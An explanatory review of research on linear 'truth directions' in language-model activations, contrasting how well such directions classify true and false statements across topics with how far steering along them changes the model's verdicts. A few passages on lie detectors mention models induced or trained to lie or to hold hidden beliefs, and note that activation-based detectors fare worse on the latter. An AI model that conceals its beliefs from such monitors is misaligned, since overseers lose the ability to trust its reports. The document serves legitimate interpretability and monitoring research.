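# Does a truth direction that classifies across domains also change a model's truth judgments across domains?

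## What does it mean to read truth from a model's activations, and to write it?

A truth direction is a vector in a large language model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. Reading truth means using a statement's position along this direction to classify it as true or false, and writing truth means moving the activations along the direction to change the model's behaviour. Some truth directions found using one kind of statement, such as claims about where cities are, also separate true from false statements in quite different material. This has encouraged talk of a general marker of truth inside language models. But successful classification doesn't show whether moving activations along the same direction would change what the model judges true in the different material, and far fewer experiments have tested this.

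### The vector at the end of a sentence

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output for every token position and adds it to the vector there. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector at each position has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers add to it in turn. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

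The activation at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position. In "The city of Hanoi is in Poland.", the activation at "Hanoi" cannot reflect the claim about Poland, but the activation at the full stop can. This is why researchers usually take the activation at or near the end of a statement, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Marks and Tegmark took it at the full stop, in layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), whose datasets many later studies reuse.

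### Reading

A linear probe multiplies each entry of that vector, x, by the matching entry of a direction θ and adds up the products. The sum, θ·x, is the statement's score. If the researcher first subtracts the dataset's average activation from x, a score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability.

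The direction itself comes from labelled examples, most often by one of two recipes, both of which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, write out. The difference-in-means direction, also called mass-mean, is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The logistic-regression direction is the vector that gives the correct labels the highest total log-probability, where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

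θ = the maximiser of Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·xᵢ)) ]

The two directions can classify about equally well and still differ, because logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid interference from another feature.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose true statements score +2 on average, false ones score −2, and the Hanoi sentence scores −1.8. The probe then gives the Hanoi sentence a probability of σ(−1.8), or 14 per cent, of being true, and correctly classifies it as false.

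Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. At 0, the probe scores every false statement above every true one, so the direction still separates them perfectly but has the wrong sign.

### Writing

To get a verdict from the model, researchers give it a few solved examples, then the Hanoi sentence, then "This statement is:". The model assigns probabilities to TRUE and FALSE as the next word. To intervene, researchers change x partway through the computation, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how those two probabilities change.

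The bluntest intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. Marks and Tegmark stored the activations from a prompt ending with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada. They then ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapping in one stored activation at a time. Three groups of activations moved the verdict towards TRUE: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, which can already be decoded into words like "true". The second group was the natural place to look for a representation of the statement's truth. But patching copies every difference between the two runs, including the city, so it can show which activations affect the verdict but can't isolate a truth direction within them.

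Steering, which is narrower, adds a scaled direction to the activation x while the model runs, giving x + αd, where d has length 1 and α is the dose. Marks and Tegmark chose the dose that would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. In the invented example, this adds 4 to the score, so the Hanoi sentence goes from −1.8 to +2.2 and the probe now gives it a 90 per cent probability of being true.

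That jump follows from arithmetic, because adding a positive multiple of θ to x raises θ·x. Whether the model becomes more likely to answer TRUE depends on what the later layers compute from x, which we can't determine from the probe alone. Marks and Tegmark measured the effect on the model's answers with the normalised indirect effect (NIE), the share of the model's normal true–false output gap that the intervention reproduces. An NIE of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the whole gap.

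Ablation removes the direction by subtracting from x its component along d, leaving x − (d·x)d. This tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports this test for capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. In one model, the direction read the behaviour with a score of 0.632, better than a statistical null, but ablating it changed nothing. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also changed nothing, while ablating one that scored 0.778 in a third cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish how high a score must be before ablation has an effect, but they show that a statistically significant probe can pick out a direction the behaviour does not need.

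### Two claims about one direction

A domain is a family of statements or tasks that share a topic, a format or a kind of truth, such as city locations, Spanish translations or sycophantic answers. Classifier generality is the claim that a direction fitted on some domains separates true from false in others. Causal generality is the claim that adding or subtracting one direction shifts truth judgments in the intended way in domains outside its training data.

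Each claim corresponds to a table with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. In the first table, the cell in the row for city locations and the column for Spanish translations holds an AUROC, which measures how well a θ fit on city locations ranks true translations above false ones. In the second table, the same cell holds an intervention effect, which measures how far the model's verdicts on translations move when the same θ is added. The diagonal cells, where the training and test domains are the same, don't measure either kind of generality. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, similarly distinguishes weak decodability (the probe works on data like its training data), strong decodability (the same probe works on systematically altered inputs) and steerability (the model uses the signal for its decisions).

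Doubling the length of θ leaves every AUROC in the first table unchanged, because the scores keep the same ranking. But it also doubles the size of the intervention in a steering experiment, so an entry in the second table means little unless that size is reported with it.

For any one cell, four combinations can occur:

| Combination | AUROC | Intervention effect | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
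| Reads and writes | High | Large, in the intended direction | Later layers use this direction, or one that overlaps with it |
| Reads only | High | Near zero | The direction carries information about truth that later layers ignore |
| Writes only | Near 0.5 | Large, in the intended direction | The vector pushes on something that drives the verdict, such as a preference for the word TRUE, but statements do not differ along it |
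| Neither | Near 0.5 | Near zero | The direction has nothing to do with truth in that domain |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a possible example of a direction that "reads only". A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but steering along its direction at four small doses, the largest 8.6 per cent of the typical activation's length, produced no response that consistently rose or fell with the dose. In one of the two models, the rate of truthful answers was 0 in 1,000 before steering and stayed there at every dose, so the test could only have detected an increase. A null result at small doses is also weaker evidence than one at large doses.

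### Why the inference is tempting

A direction fitted on statements about cities that also separates true from false translations can hardly be a direction for geography. Wording doesn't explain most of the transfer in Marks and Tegmark's data either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the text alone and tested them on the same transfers. From city statements and their negations to negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published difference-in-means probes had scored 0.96 on LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 on the 70B model. The published probes did transfer poorly from "larger than" to "smaller than", scoring only 0.07 and 0.55. If neither topic nor wording explains most of the transfer, the best remaining candidate seems to be a variable that the model computes for truth, presumably because the variable is useful in producing its output.

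*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can develop a truth encoding that affects its output. The study trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because information about which kind of text it was processing helped it predict what came next.

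The direction a probe finds may not be the one the model uses. A classifier can rely on anything that correlates with truth in its training statements, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of the field that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about steering studies in general and treats readout plus steering as a stronger test than either alone. Even Ravfogel and colleagues' result supports only the claim that some truth encoding feeds into prediction. A vector fitted to a few hundred labelled sentences may capture that encoding or a correlate of it.

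A monitor that flags suspect answers only needs to read truth from the model's activations, so it would work just as well if the model made no use of the truth direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that a truth probe scored as true. This filter kept 80 per cent of the answers and raised the share that were correct from 55 to 64 per cent. Auditing also requires only reading, but the reading must be much more reliable than it is today. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors improved with model capability across 31 open models when a prompt induced the lying. However, the detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities performed much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

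A method that uses a truth direction to make a model more truthful has to write to the model's activations. To work on questions that nobody has labelled, the writing must also be effective in new domains. A high AUROC in those domains does not guarantee that writing along the direction will change the model's truth judgments there.

### How general is reading?

Early results were discouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on LLaMA-30B's activations for statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. The probes reached 81 to 83 per cent accuracy on scientific facts, a topic absent from training, but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), which is worse than guessing. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in *Truth is Universal* that this happens because truth occupies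 a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false statements whatever their grammar, and a second also separates them but reverses sign when the sentence contains a "not". A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences picks up a mixture of the two, so the reversed second direction lowers its accuracy on negated sentences. A probe for the general direction alone classified simple statements with about 95 per cent accuracy. For lies in more realistic scenarios, the paper's conference abstract reports 82 per cent accuracy, while an online summary reports 95.

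Liu and colleagues tried to make a probe generalise by training it on many varied datasets. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82 per cent on that set but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets. Training on 41 datasets instead raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for asking the model whether the answer was right. That is well above chance but still well short of a dependable detector. Ten examples per dataset worked nearly as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

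Bao and colleagues attribute the failures on negation more to weak models than to weak probes. Probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on negations in all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded in all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success required only an AUROC above 0.5. Bao and colleagues also found transfer from simple statements to question answering. But Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer only between short conversations that ended on a lie, and poor transfer to longer ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) states a still more pessimistic result in its title, for probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct.

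How well a truth direction generalizes depends heavily on the layer and the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe for city statements had an AUROC near 0 on their negations, meaning it almost always ranked false negations above true ones. This reversal disappeared by the middle layers. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the general and negation-sensitive directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variance. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture captures one point in a transition across layers. Their probes also failed on statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. A probe trained on claims about two listed cities scored 0.57 on claims about five, but a probe trained on the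 five-city claims scored 0.82, so the activations did contain some truth information about those claims, along a different direction. One proposed explanation for such mixed results is the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that truth directions range from domain-general to domain-specific.

The training data may matter most. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations, following Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.607 on answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave under a persona such as a flat-earther. It scored 0.070 on questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it, so it was mostly tracking obedience. The team then trained a probe in a chat format and added questions that the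 model was instructed to answer falsely. This probe scored 0.976 on the personas and 1.000 on the formatting test. The persona score is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas but was designed to stop the probe from confusing truth with obedience.

Nearly all of this work provides results for the first table but not the second. Liu and colleagues leave interventions to future research, Bao and colleagues say they did not examine causal effects, and Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's outputs. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did intervene on Bürger and colleagues' probe. They first broke it into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe flipped the model's behaviour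 in 6.1 per cent of cases. When they also took account of how the features activate in choosing which to ablate, the figure was 17.6 per cent.

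## Does a truth direction learned on one topic change the model's judgments on another?

Marks and Tegmark ran the first study that measured both kinds of transfer for the same directions. They fitted truth directions on statements about cities or numbers and checked how well these classified statements about Spanish–English translation. Then they added the directions to the activations of two LLaMA-2 models while the models judged the translation statements. Some directions moved the verdicts nearly as far as a real change in truth value would have, while others that classified the statements about as well barely moved the verdicts. Every intervention used this same test domain, so the results fill only one column of the second table.

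### Where to add the direction

Marks and Tegmark used the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto to choose where to fit their directions, measuring how much each copied activation raised log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word. Three groups of activations mattered, and they chose the one over the statement's last word and full stop. At that point the model has read the whole claim but doesn't have to answer yet, so the activations could represent a judgment of the claim rather than a choice of word. Marks and Tegmark fitted their directions on the group's deepest layer, showing the model each statement alone, with no solved examples.

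For the interventions, they added the direction to every activation in the group. In LLaMA-2-13B, these were the activations at two token positions around the full stop in each of layers 8 to 14, according to *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026).

### How much to add

Marks and Tegmark's rule for the dose, which lifts the average false statement to the score of the average true one, works out as

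α = d·(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

For the difference-in-means recipe, d points along μ⁺ − μ⁻, and the vector added is μ⁺ − μ⁻ itself. A logistic-regression direction usually differs somewhat. If it makes an angle φ with μ⁺ − μ⁻, the vector added has the length of μ⁺ − μ⁻ multiplied by cos φ, so at 60 degrees it is half as long. The rule therefore shifts activations by the distance between μ⁺ and μ⁻ measured along each probe's direction, and this shift is smaller for the logistic-regression direction.

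The total shift can also be larger than the rule suggests, because each addition stays in the residual stream's running sum. After seven layers, the shift at one position can be several times the calibrated vector, unless the layers in between counteract it. This applies to both recipes, so it doesn't favour either, but a strong effect may come from a shift larger than the distance between the average false and average true activations.

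### Measuring the change in the verdict

The test prompt gave two solved examples, that "fruta" means "goat" (FALSE) and that "carne" means "meat" (TRUE). Then came the statement to judge and "This statement is:". For each statement, Marks and Tegmark computed P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Call the average of this difference D₊ for true statements and D₋ for false ones, and write D′ for the same averages after the intervention. The NIE for each direction of change is then

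NIE (false → true) = (D′₋ − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

NIE (true → false) = (D′₊ − D₊) / (D₋ − D₊)

The first formula applies when the researchers add the direction to false statements, the second when they subtract it from true ones.

In an example with invented probabilities, the model gives TRUE 0.80 and FALSE 0.10 on average for true statements, so D₊ = 0.70. For false statements it gives TRUE 0.20 and FALSE 0.70, so D₋ = −0.50. The normal gap is 1.20. After the researchers add the direction to the false statements, the model gives TRUE 0.65 and FALSE 0.25, so D′₋ = 0.40. The NIE is (0.40 + 0.50) / 1.20 = 0.75, which means the intervention moved the average for false statements three quarters of the way to the average for true ones.

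The NIE measures how far the average difference shifts, so an NIE of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the verdicts flipped. In the invented example, an NIE of 0.13 would leave the average difference at −0.34, still clearly on the FALSE side, while an NIE of 0.77 would bring it to +0.42. Values above 1 are possible when the intervention makes the model more confident than it is on real examples.

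### What happened to the Spanish statements

The table gives the NIEs for every direction that Marks and Tegmark tested. Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without using truth labels. The last two rows use a direction for probable text, which comes from material that has no truth labels.

| Training statements | Recipe | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
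|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
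| "Larger than" | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
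| Probable text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On the 13B model, the difference-in-means and logistic-regression directions fitted on cities classified the translations with very similar accuracy, but the difference-in-means direction moved the model's verdicts about five times as far. Their accuracy alone gave no reason to expect this difference. Under idealised assumptions, logistic regression finds the difference in means corrected for how statements vary within each class.

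Some of the gap may come from steering strength, since the logistic-regression vector is the shorter of the two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) controlled for strength on three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. On TruthfulQA, the direction that classified best moved the margin between the true answer and the best false one 21 to 64 per cent as far as the difference in means did. Their best classifier was a corrected difference in means, not a trained logistic regression, but the result makes it unlikely that strength explains the whole gap on LLaMA-2-13B. They fitted and tested the directions on the same dataset, so their experiment doesn't test transfer between topics.

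On the 70B model, most of the gap between logistic regression and difference-in-means closes. The logistic-regression direction from cities even beats difference-in-means at switching the model's judgment from true to false, 0.99 against 0.89. Marks and Tegmark think that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that applies across topics. The 70B results fit this, because the method used to find the direction should matter less if topics share a representation.

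In the 70B model, all the directions fitted on true and false statements were better at making the model reject true translations (0.89 to 1.03) than at making it accept false ones (0.54 to 0.81). A vector that only disrupted the model's processing of the statement might also lower its confidence in TRUE, and the table includes no random vector of equal length to measure that effect. Patching showed information collecting over the full stop for city statements but not for translations. The intervention still worked on translations, so patching one activation at a time doesn't fully show where a direction can take effect.

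### Better reading with weaker writing

The number statements compare values between fifty-one and ninety-nine, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Directions fitted on "larger than" statements alone already transferred to translations. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to the training data, accuracy on translations rose to above 95 per cent for every recipe. But on the 13B model, the difference-in-means NIEs fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. They call this surprising and do not explain it.

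A likely explanation is that the two sets of number statements separate in opposite directions in the 13B model, so what points towards "true" for "larger than" points towards "false" for "smaller than". Since the sets are equal in size, the combined difference in means is the average of the two separate ones, and whatever reverses between them cancels out. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the effects of the two vectors on the verdict add up, "smaller than" alone would have an NIE of 2 × 0.26 − 0.71 = −0.19 for false to true and 2 × 0.53 − 0.79 = 0.27 for true to false, so it would have little of the intended effect on the model's judgments of the translations.

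If so, most of the "larger than" direction's effect came from the part that cancels. That part cannot represent truth, because it reverses when the statement says "smaller" instead of "larger". Removing it would improve classification, because it causes the probe to misclassify other statements, but it would also weaken the intervention. The estimate is crude because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Testing "smaller than" by itself would settle the question, but Marks and Tegmark did not do this.

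The same arithmetic gives a much more encouraging result for cities. Adding the negated statements raised the 13B NIEs from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97, which implies that the negated statements alone would give about 0.93 and 1.04. Both halves of the training data therefore seem to yield directions that shift judgments about Spanish words. On the 70B model, adding "smaller than" statements left the NIEs almost unchanged. Marks and Tegmark's plots for that model show true and false statements of both number types separating along a common direction, but the alignment can only be partial, given how poorly the published 70B probe transferred between the two types.

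### A direction for probable text

Marks and Tegmark built the direction for probable text as a control. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages on any subject, then ended some with the token the model ranked most likely and others with the token it ranked hundredth. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction for how expected the last token is. The passages include market reports and programming questions, and their endings are not labelled true or false.

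This direction is a poor truth classifier overall, and it does worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated ones. For example, among countries that could follow "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability to France, which would make the statement false. Yet on the 13B model, the difference-in-means version scored NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54 on translations, higher than any logistic-regression direction fitted on true and false statements.

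In the one domain where Marks and Tegmark intervened, Spanish translations, the probable-text direction also classifies truth. A statement's truth and its probability correlate at 0.95 there, so a good classifier for probable text is also a good classifier for true translations. The result therefore doesn't show a direction that changes the model's truth judgments without classifying truth, which would raise the question of whether the model normally uses the direction at all. The probable-text direction differs from a truth direction only because it fails to classify truth in other domains, and nobody measured its effect on the model's judgments there.

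The correlation between truth and text probability is a problem for the whole column. City statements also show it, at 0.85, so part of the effect that a direction fitted on cities has on translations may come from text probability. On the 70B model, the probable-text direction scores 0.68 for false to true, which equals or exceeds the scores of three of the four difference-in-means truth directions. It is therefore hard to attribute the false-to-true effect on that model to truth in particular.

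Other results in the table are harder to explain by probability. Truth and probability correlate at −0.63 in the negated city statements, so training on both the city statements and their negations should cancel much of the probability component. If probability explained the effects, the NIEs on the 13B model should have dropped, but they rose to well above those of the probable-text direction. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted the directions from true statements on the 70B model, the truth directions reached 0.89 or more, while the difference-in-means direction for probable text reached 0.27. That difference also makes it less likely that the strong true-to-false effects come from merely disturbing the model, although the vectors may differ in length.

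A better test would use negated translations, where the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89. Adding a truth direction to "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'" should still move the verdict towards TRUE. If the probable-text direction works by making "meat" seem like the expected ending, and the model takes the "not" into account, adding that direction should move the verdict towards FALSE. Marks and Tegmark used this dataset to test classification, but they reported interventions only on the affirmative translations.

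### One way of asking

For every judgment in the study, the model chose between the words TRUE and FALSE after seeing two solved examples. A vector could in principle raise the probability of the word TRUE without changing how the model judges the statement. This is less likely because the directions came from statements alone, with no question or answer words nearby. Swapping the labels, so that the model has to answer FALSE for true statements, would test for this more directly.

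Applying a direction learned from bare statements to prompted ones is also a kind of transfer, and newer work suggests that it doesn't always work. Poulis and colleagues compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted after the model had read a question such as "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the two sets of directions were almost at right angles in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in some layers the probes from bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the prompted ones. Probes from differently worded questions agreed closely with each other. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions evidently still worked in a prompt with solved examples, but it is unknown how much of the effect would remain with an explicit question on a newer model.

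The statements are also easy and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark point out that such statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". A direction for common belief would pass every test in the table but be of little use for correcting popular misconceptions.

### Later experiments

Bayat Makou and colleagues replicated the central result on the same model and test statements. They repeated the difference-in-means intervention with cities and their negations on LLaMA-2-13B and obtained NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98 on translations, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied the method to premises, also on LLaMA-2-13B, and the logistic-regression direction again had the smaller effect.

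Newer models can be steered in the same way, at least within a topic. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. Removing a single direction turned 98.6 to 100 per cent of the correct answers into wrong ones. When allowed to answer freely, some models replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a particular answer word. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, fitted each direction on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested it on the rest. Their interventions switched True and False labels in almost all cases on Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo and SmolLM3, and less reliably on Qwen3. Neither study reports how a direction from one topic affects judgments on another, so both sets of results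 belong on the diagonal of the second table.

The advantage of difference-in-means may not be general either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) compared four kinds of direction on 16 models and three topics: city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. The study cut off each statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is located in", and shifted the activation at that point both ways along each direction. It then measured how much more the shift changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. Difference-in-means had the weakest effect, at 0.155. A support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, did somewhat better. Bürger and colleagues' method, which separates truth from negation, scored 0.411, and a new probe that uses every word of the statement scored 0.439.

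Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's NIEs are not comparable with Marks and Tegmark's. Theirs are normalised interaction effects, which divide the extra change in the correct ending's log-probability by the noise in the data and ignore its sign. They show whether a direction affects correct endings specifically, but not whether it pushes them the intended way. The intervention also comes before the statement has a truth value, while the difference-in-means direction came from the end of finished statements. This mismatch can't fully explain that direction's results, because Bürger and colleagues' direction also came from the end of the statement and worked much better. The ranking of recipes seems to depend on where researchers intervene and what they ask the model to do.

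Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested classification across their three topics, but they pooled the steering effects over all pairs of model and dataset. Bürger and colleagues' direction again had a strong effect on truth judgments when used for steering, but it did not classify statements reliably. It performed poorly on statements about invented places and drugs, which are neither true nor false, and did not transfer well between topics.

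Two studies come closer to testing whether a direction learned on one topic changes judgments on another, though neither measures true/false verdicts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) steered a Llama-8B model on factual questions held out from training, and found that most of the domain-specific directions made correct answers more likely, while the most general direction made them less likely. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) comes closest to Marks and Tegmark's design, but for a direction that represents the authority of a source. A direction fitted on facts about states classified prompts about countries with an AUROC of at least 0.995, and one fitted on countries classified prompts about states perfectly. Using each direction to intervene in the other domain had an effect of at most 0.038 on which source the model relied on, in any of 28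 layers.

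## Does changing how true a premise looks change what the model infers from it?

Marks and Tegmark moved a statement's activations and then asked the model whether that same statement was true. A stricter test is to look at inference. If a direction carries the model's assessment of a premise, moving the premise's activations along it should also change the model's assessment of what follows from the premise. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tried this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They measured the effect with a probe rather than from the model's answers, and the probe's scores for the conclusions shifted modestly in the expected direction.

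### Why inference is a stricter test

Suppose a prompt first states that December falls in New York's winter and then that New York's days are shortest in December. Subtracting a truth direction from the first sentence's activations should make the model judge the second sentence less likely to be true. If the second sentence names June instead, the same subtraction should make the model judge it more likely to be true. A vector that pushes every later statement towards "true" or "false" gets one of these two cases wrong, even though it could do well when the model only has to label a statement TRUE or FALSE.

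The test also can't succeed through arithmetic alone, because the intervention adds nothing directly to the second sentence's activations. They can change only through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

When a premise precedes a statement, accuracy is no longer a good standard for the probe either. If the prompt claims that December is not in New York's winter, a reader might treat this as an imaginary scenario and reasonably reject the claim about short days. Schouten and colleagues therefore grade probes by coherence, meaning how logically consistent their scores are across related sentences. They don't expect a probe that tracks only a correlate of truth to score consistently.

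### Moving the premises

The study dates from 2024, and its July 2025 revision is subtitled "'truth directions' are context sensitive". Its intervention uses EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with facts that support the right answers. A typical prompt begins with the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, followed by premises such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct.' The last line is the hypothesis, which labels one of the two answers correct or incorrect. The premises entail the right answer and contradict the wrong one.

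Schouten and colleagues fitted directions at the full stop after the hypothesis, in prompts with affirmed premises. They compared difference-in-means, logistic regression and a new variant of contrast-consistent search, which had not converged reliably on their data. The variant takes the activations x⁺ and x⁻ of each hypothesis with the endings "correct" and "incorrect", and looks for a mirror that maps one onto the other. Its direction is the line perpendicular to that mirror:

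θ = the minimiser of the average of ‖x⁺ − (x⁻ − 2(θ·x⁻)θ)‖², where θ has length 1

Like the original, it uses no truth labels.

They then used Marks and Tegmark's method on the same model, Llama-2-13B. In layers 8 to 14, they subtracted each direction from the activations at the word "correct" in the premise and at the full stop after it. They then scored the hypothesis at every layer with the same direction they had subtracted from the premises.

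Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the other two recipes. A shorter vector could partly explain this in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, but not here, because Schouten and colleagues gave all the vectors the same length. However, each recipe's effect was measured with its own probe, so the smaller effect could come from how the logistic-regression probe scores the hypothesis as well as from how the shifted premise influences it.

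Even a model that reasons correctly could show a fall of only ten points, because a conclusion can be true when an argument for it fails, and the model may know about New York's daylight without the premises. It is fairer to compare this fall with the one that occurs when the prompt itself calls the premises incorrect. At the layer where the difference-in-means probe was most accurate, it gave entailed hypotheses an average probability of 0.86 after affirmed premises and 0.58 after denied ones, a fall of 28 points. Moving the activations therefore had at most a little over a third of the effect of changing the word. The comparison is rough, because the ten-point fall may come from a different layer or recipe.

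When the vector moves entailed and contradicted hypotheses in opposite directions, that is good evidence that it does more than push everything one way, but it doesn't prove that the model reasons from the premise. A premise about December shares a word with the answer "December" and none with "June", so a cruder process that matches words in the answers to words in premises the model treats as true could produce the same pattern.

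### The same probes react to nonsense

Schouten and colleagues also tested how the probes' scores respond to premises that should make no difference. Some were gibberish, made by replacing the letters of a real premise with random ones. Others were distractors, facts that EntailmentBank's annotators had considered but left out of the argument. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B at each probe's most accurate layer. The last two columns show how much the hypothesis's score changed, as a multiple of the change caused by the real premises, so 1 means the irrelevant premise changed the score by just as much.

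| Source of the score | Prompts used for fitting | Accuracy with real premises | Effect of gibberish | Effect of distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Without premises | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Logistic regression | Without premises | 0.93 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Mirror method | Without premises | 0.94 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Difference-in-means | With premises | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | With premises | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
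| Mirror method | With premises | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| The model's own output | None | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

Even when probes were fitted with premises, as in the intervention, their outputs shifted at least half as much for gibberish as for real premises. Gibberish can't bear on the answer, though some of the other distractors may. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to a model.

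Among the probes fitted with premises, logistic regression was the most accurate and the least affected by irrelevant text, but subtracting its direction from the premises had the weakest effect. Marks and Tegmark found the same gap, in the same model, between how well a direction classifies statements and how much it changes the model's judgments.

The intervention result still stands despite the sensitivity to nonsense. The multiples in the table don't distinguish rises in score from falls, so they may largely reflect scatter, which would not move entailed and contradicted hypotheses in opposite directions on average. But the sensitivity does make it important that Schouten and colleagues moved only real premises, with no gibberish control. If moving a gibberish premise along the direction also changed the hypothesis's score, the effect would depend less on inference than it appears to.

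### What the probe can't establish

The intervention shows that altering a premise changes where a later statement falls along the truth direction. It does not show whether the model would then give a different answer, because a statement's position along that direction may track the model's truth judgment without affecting it.

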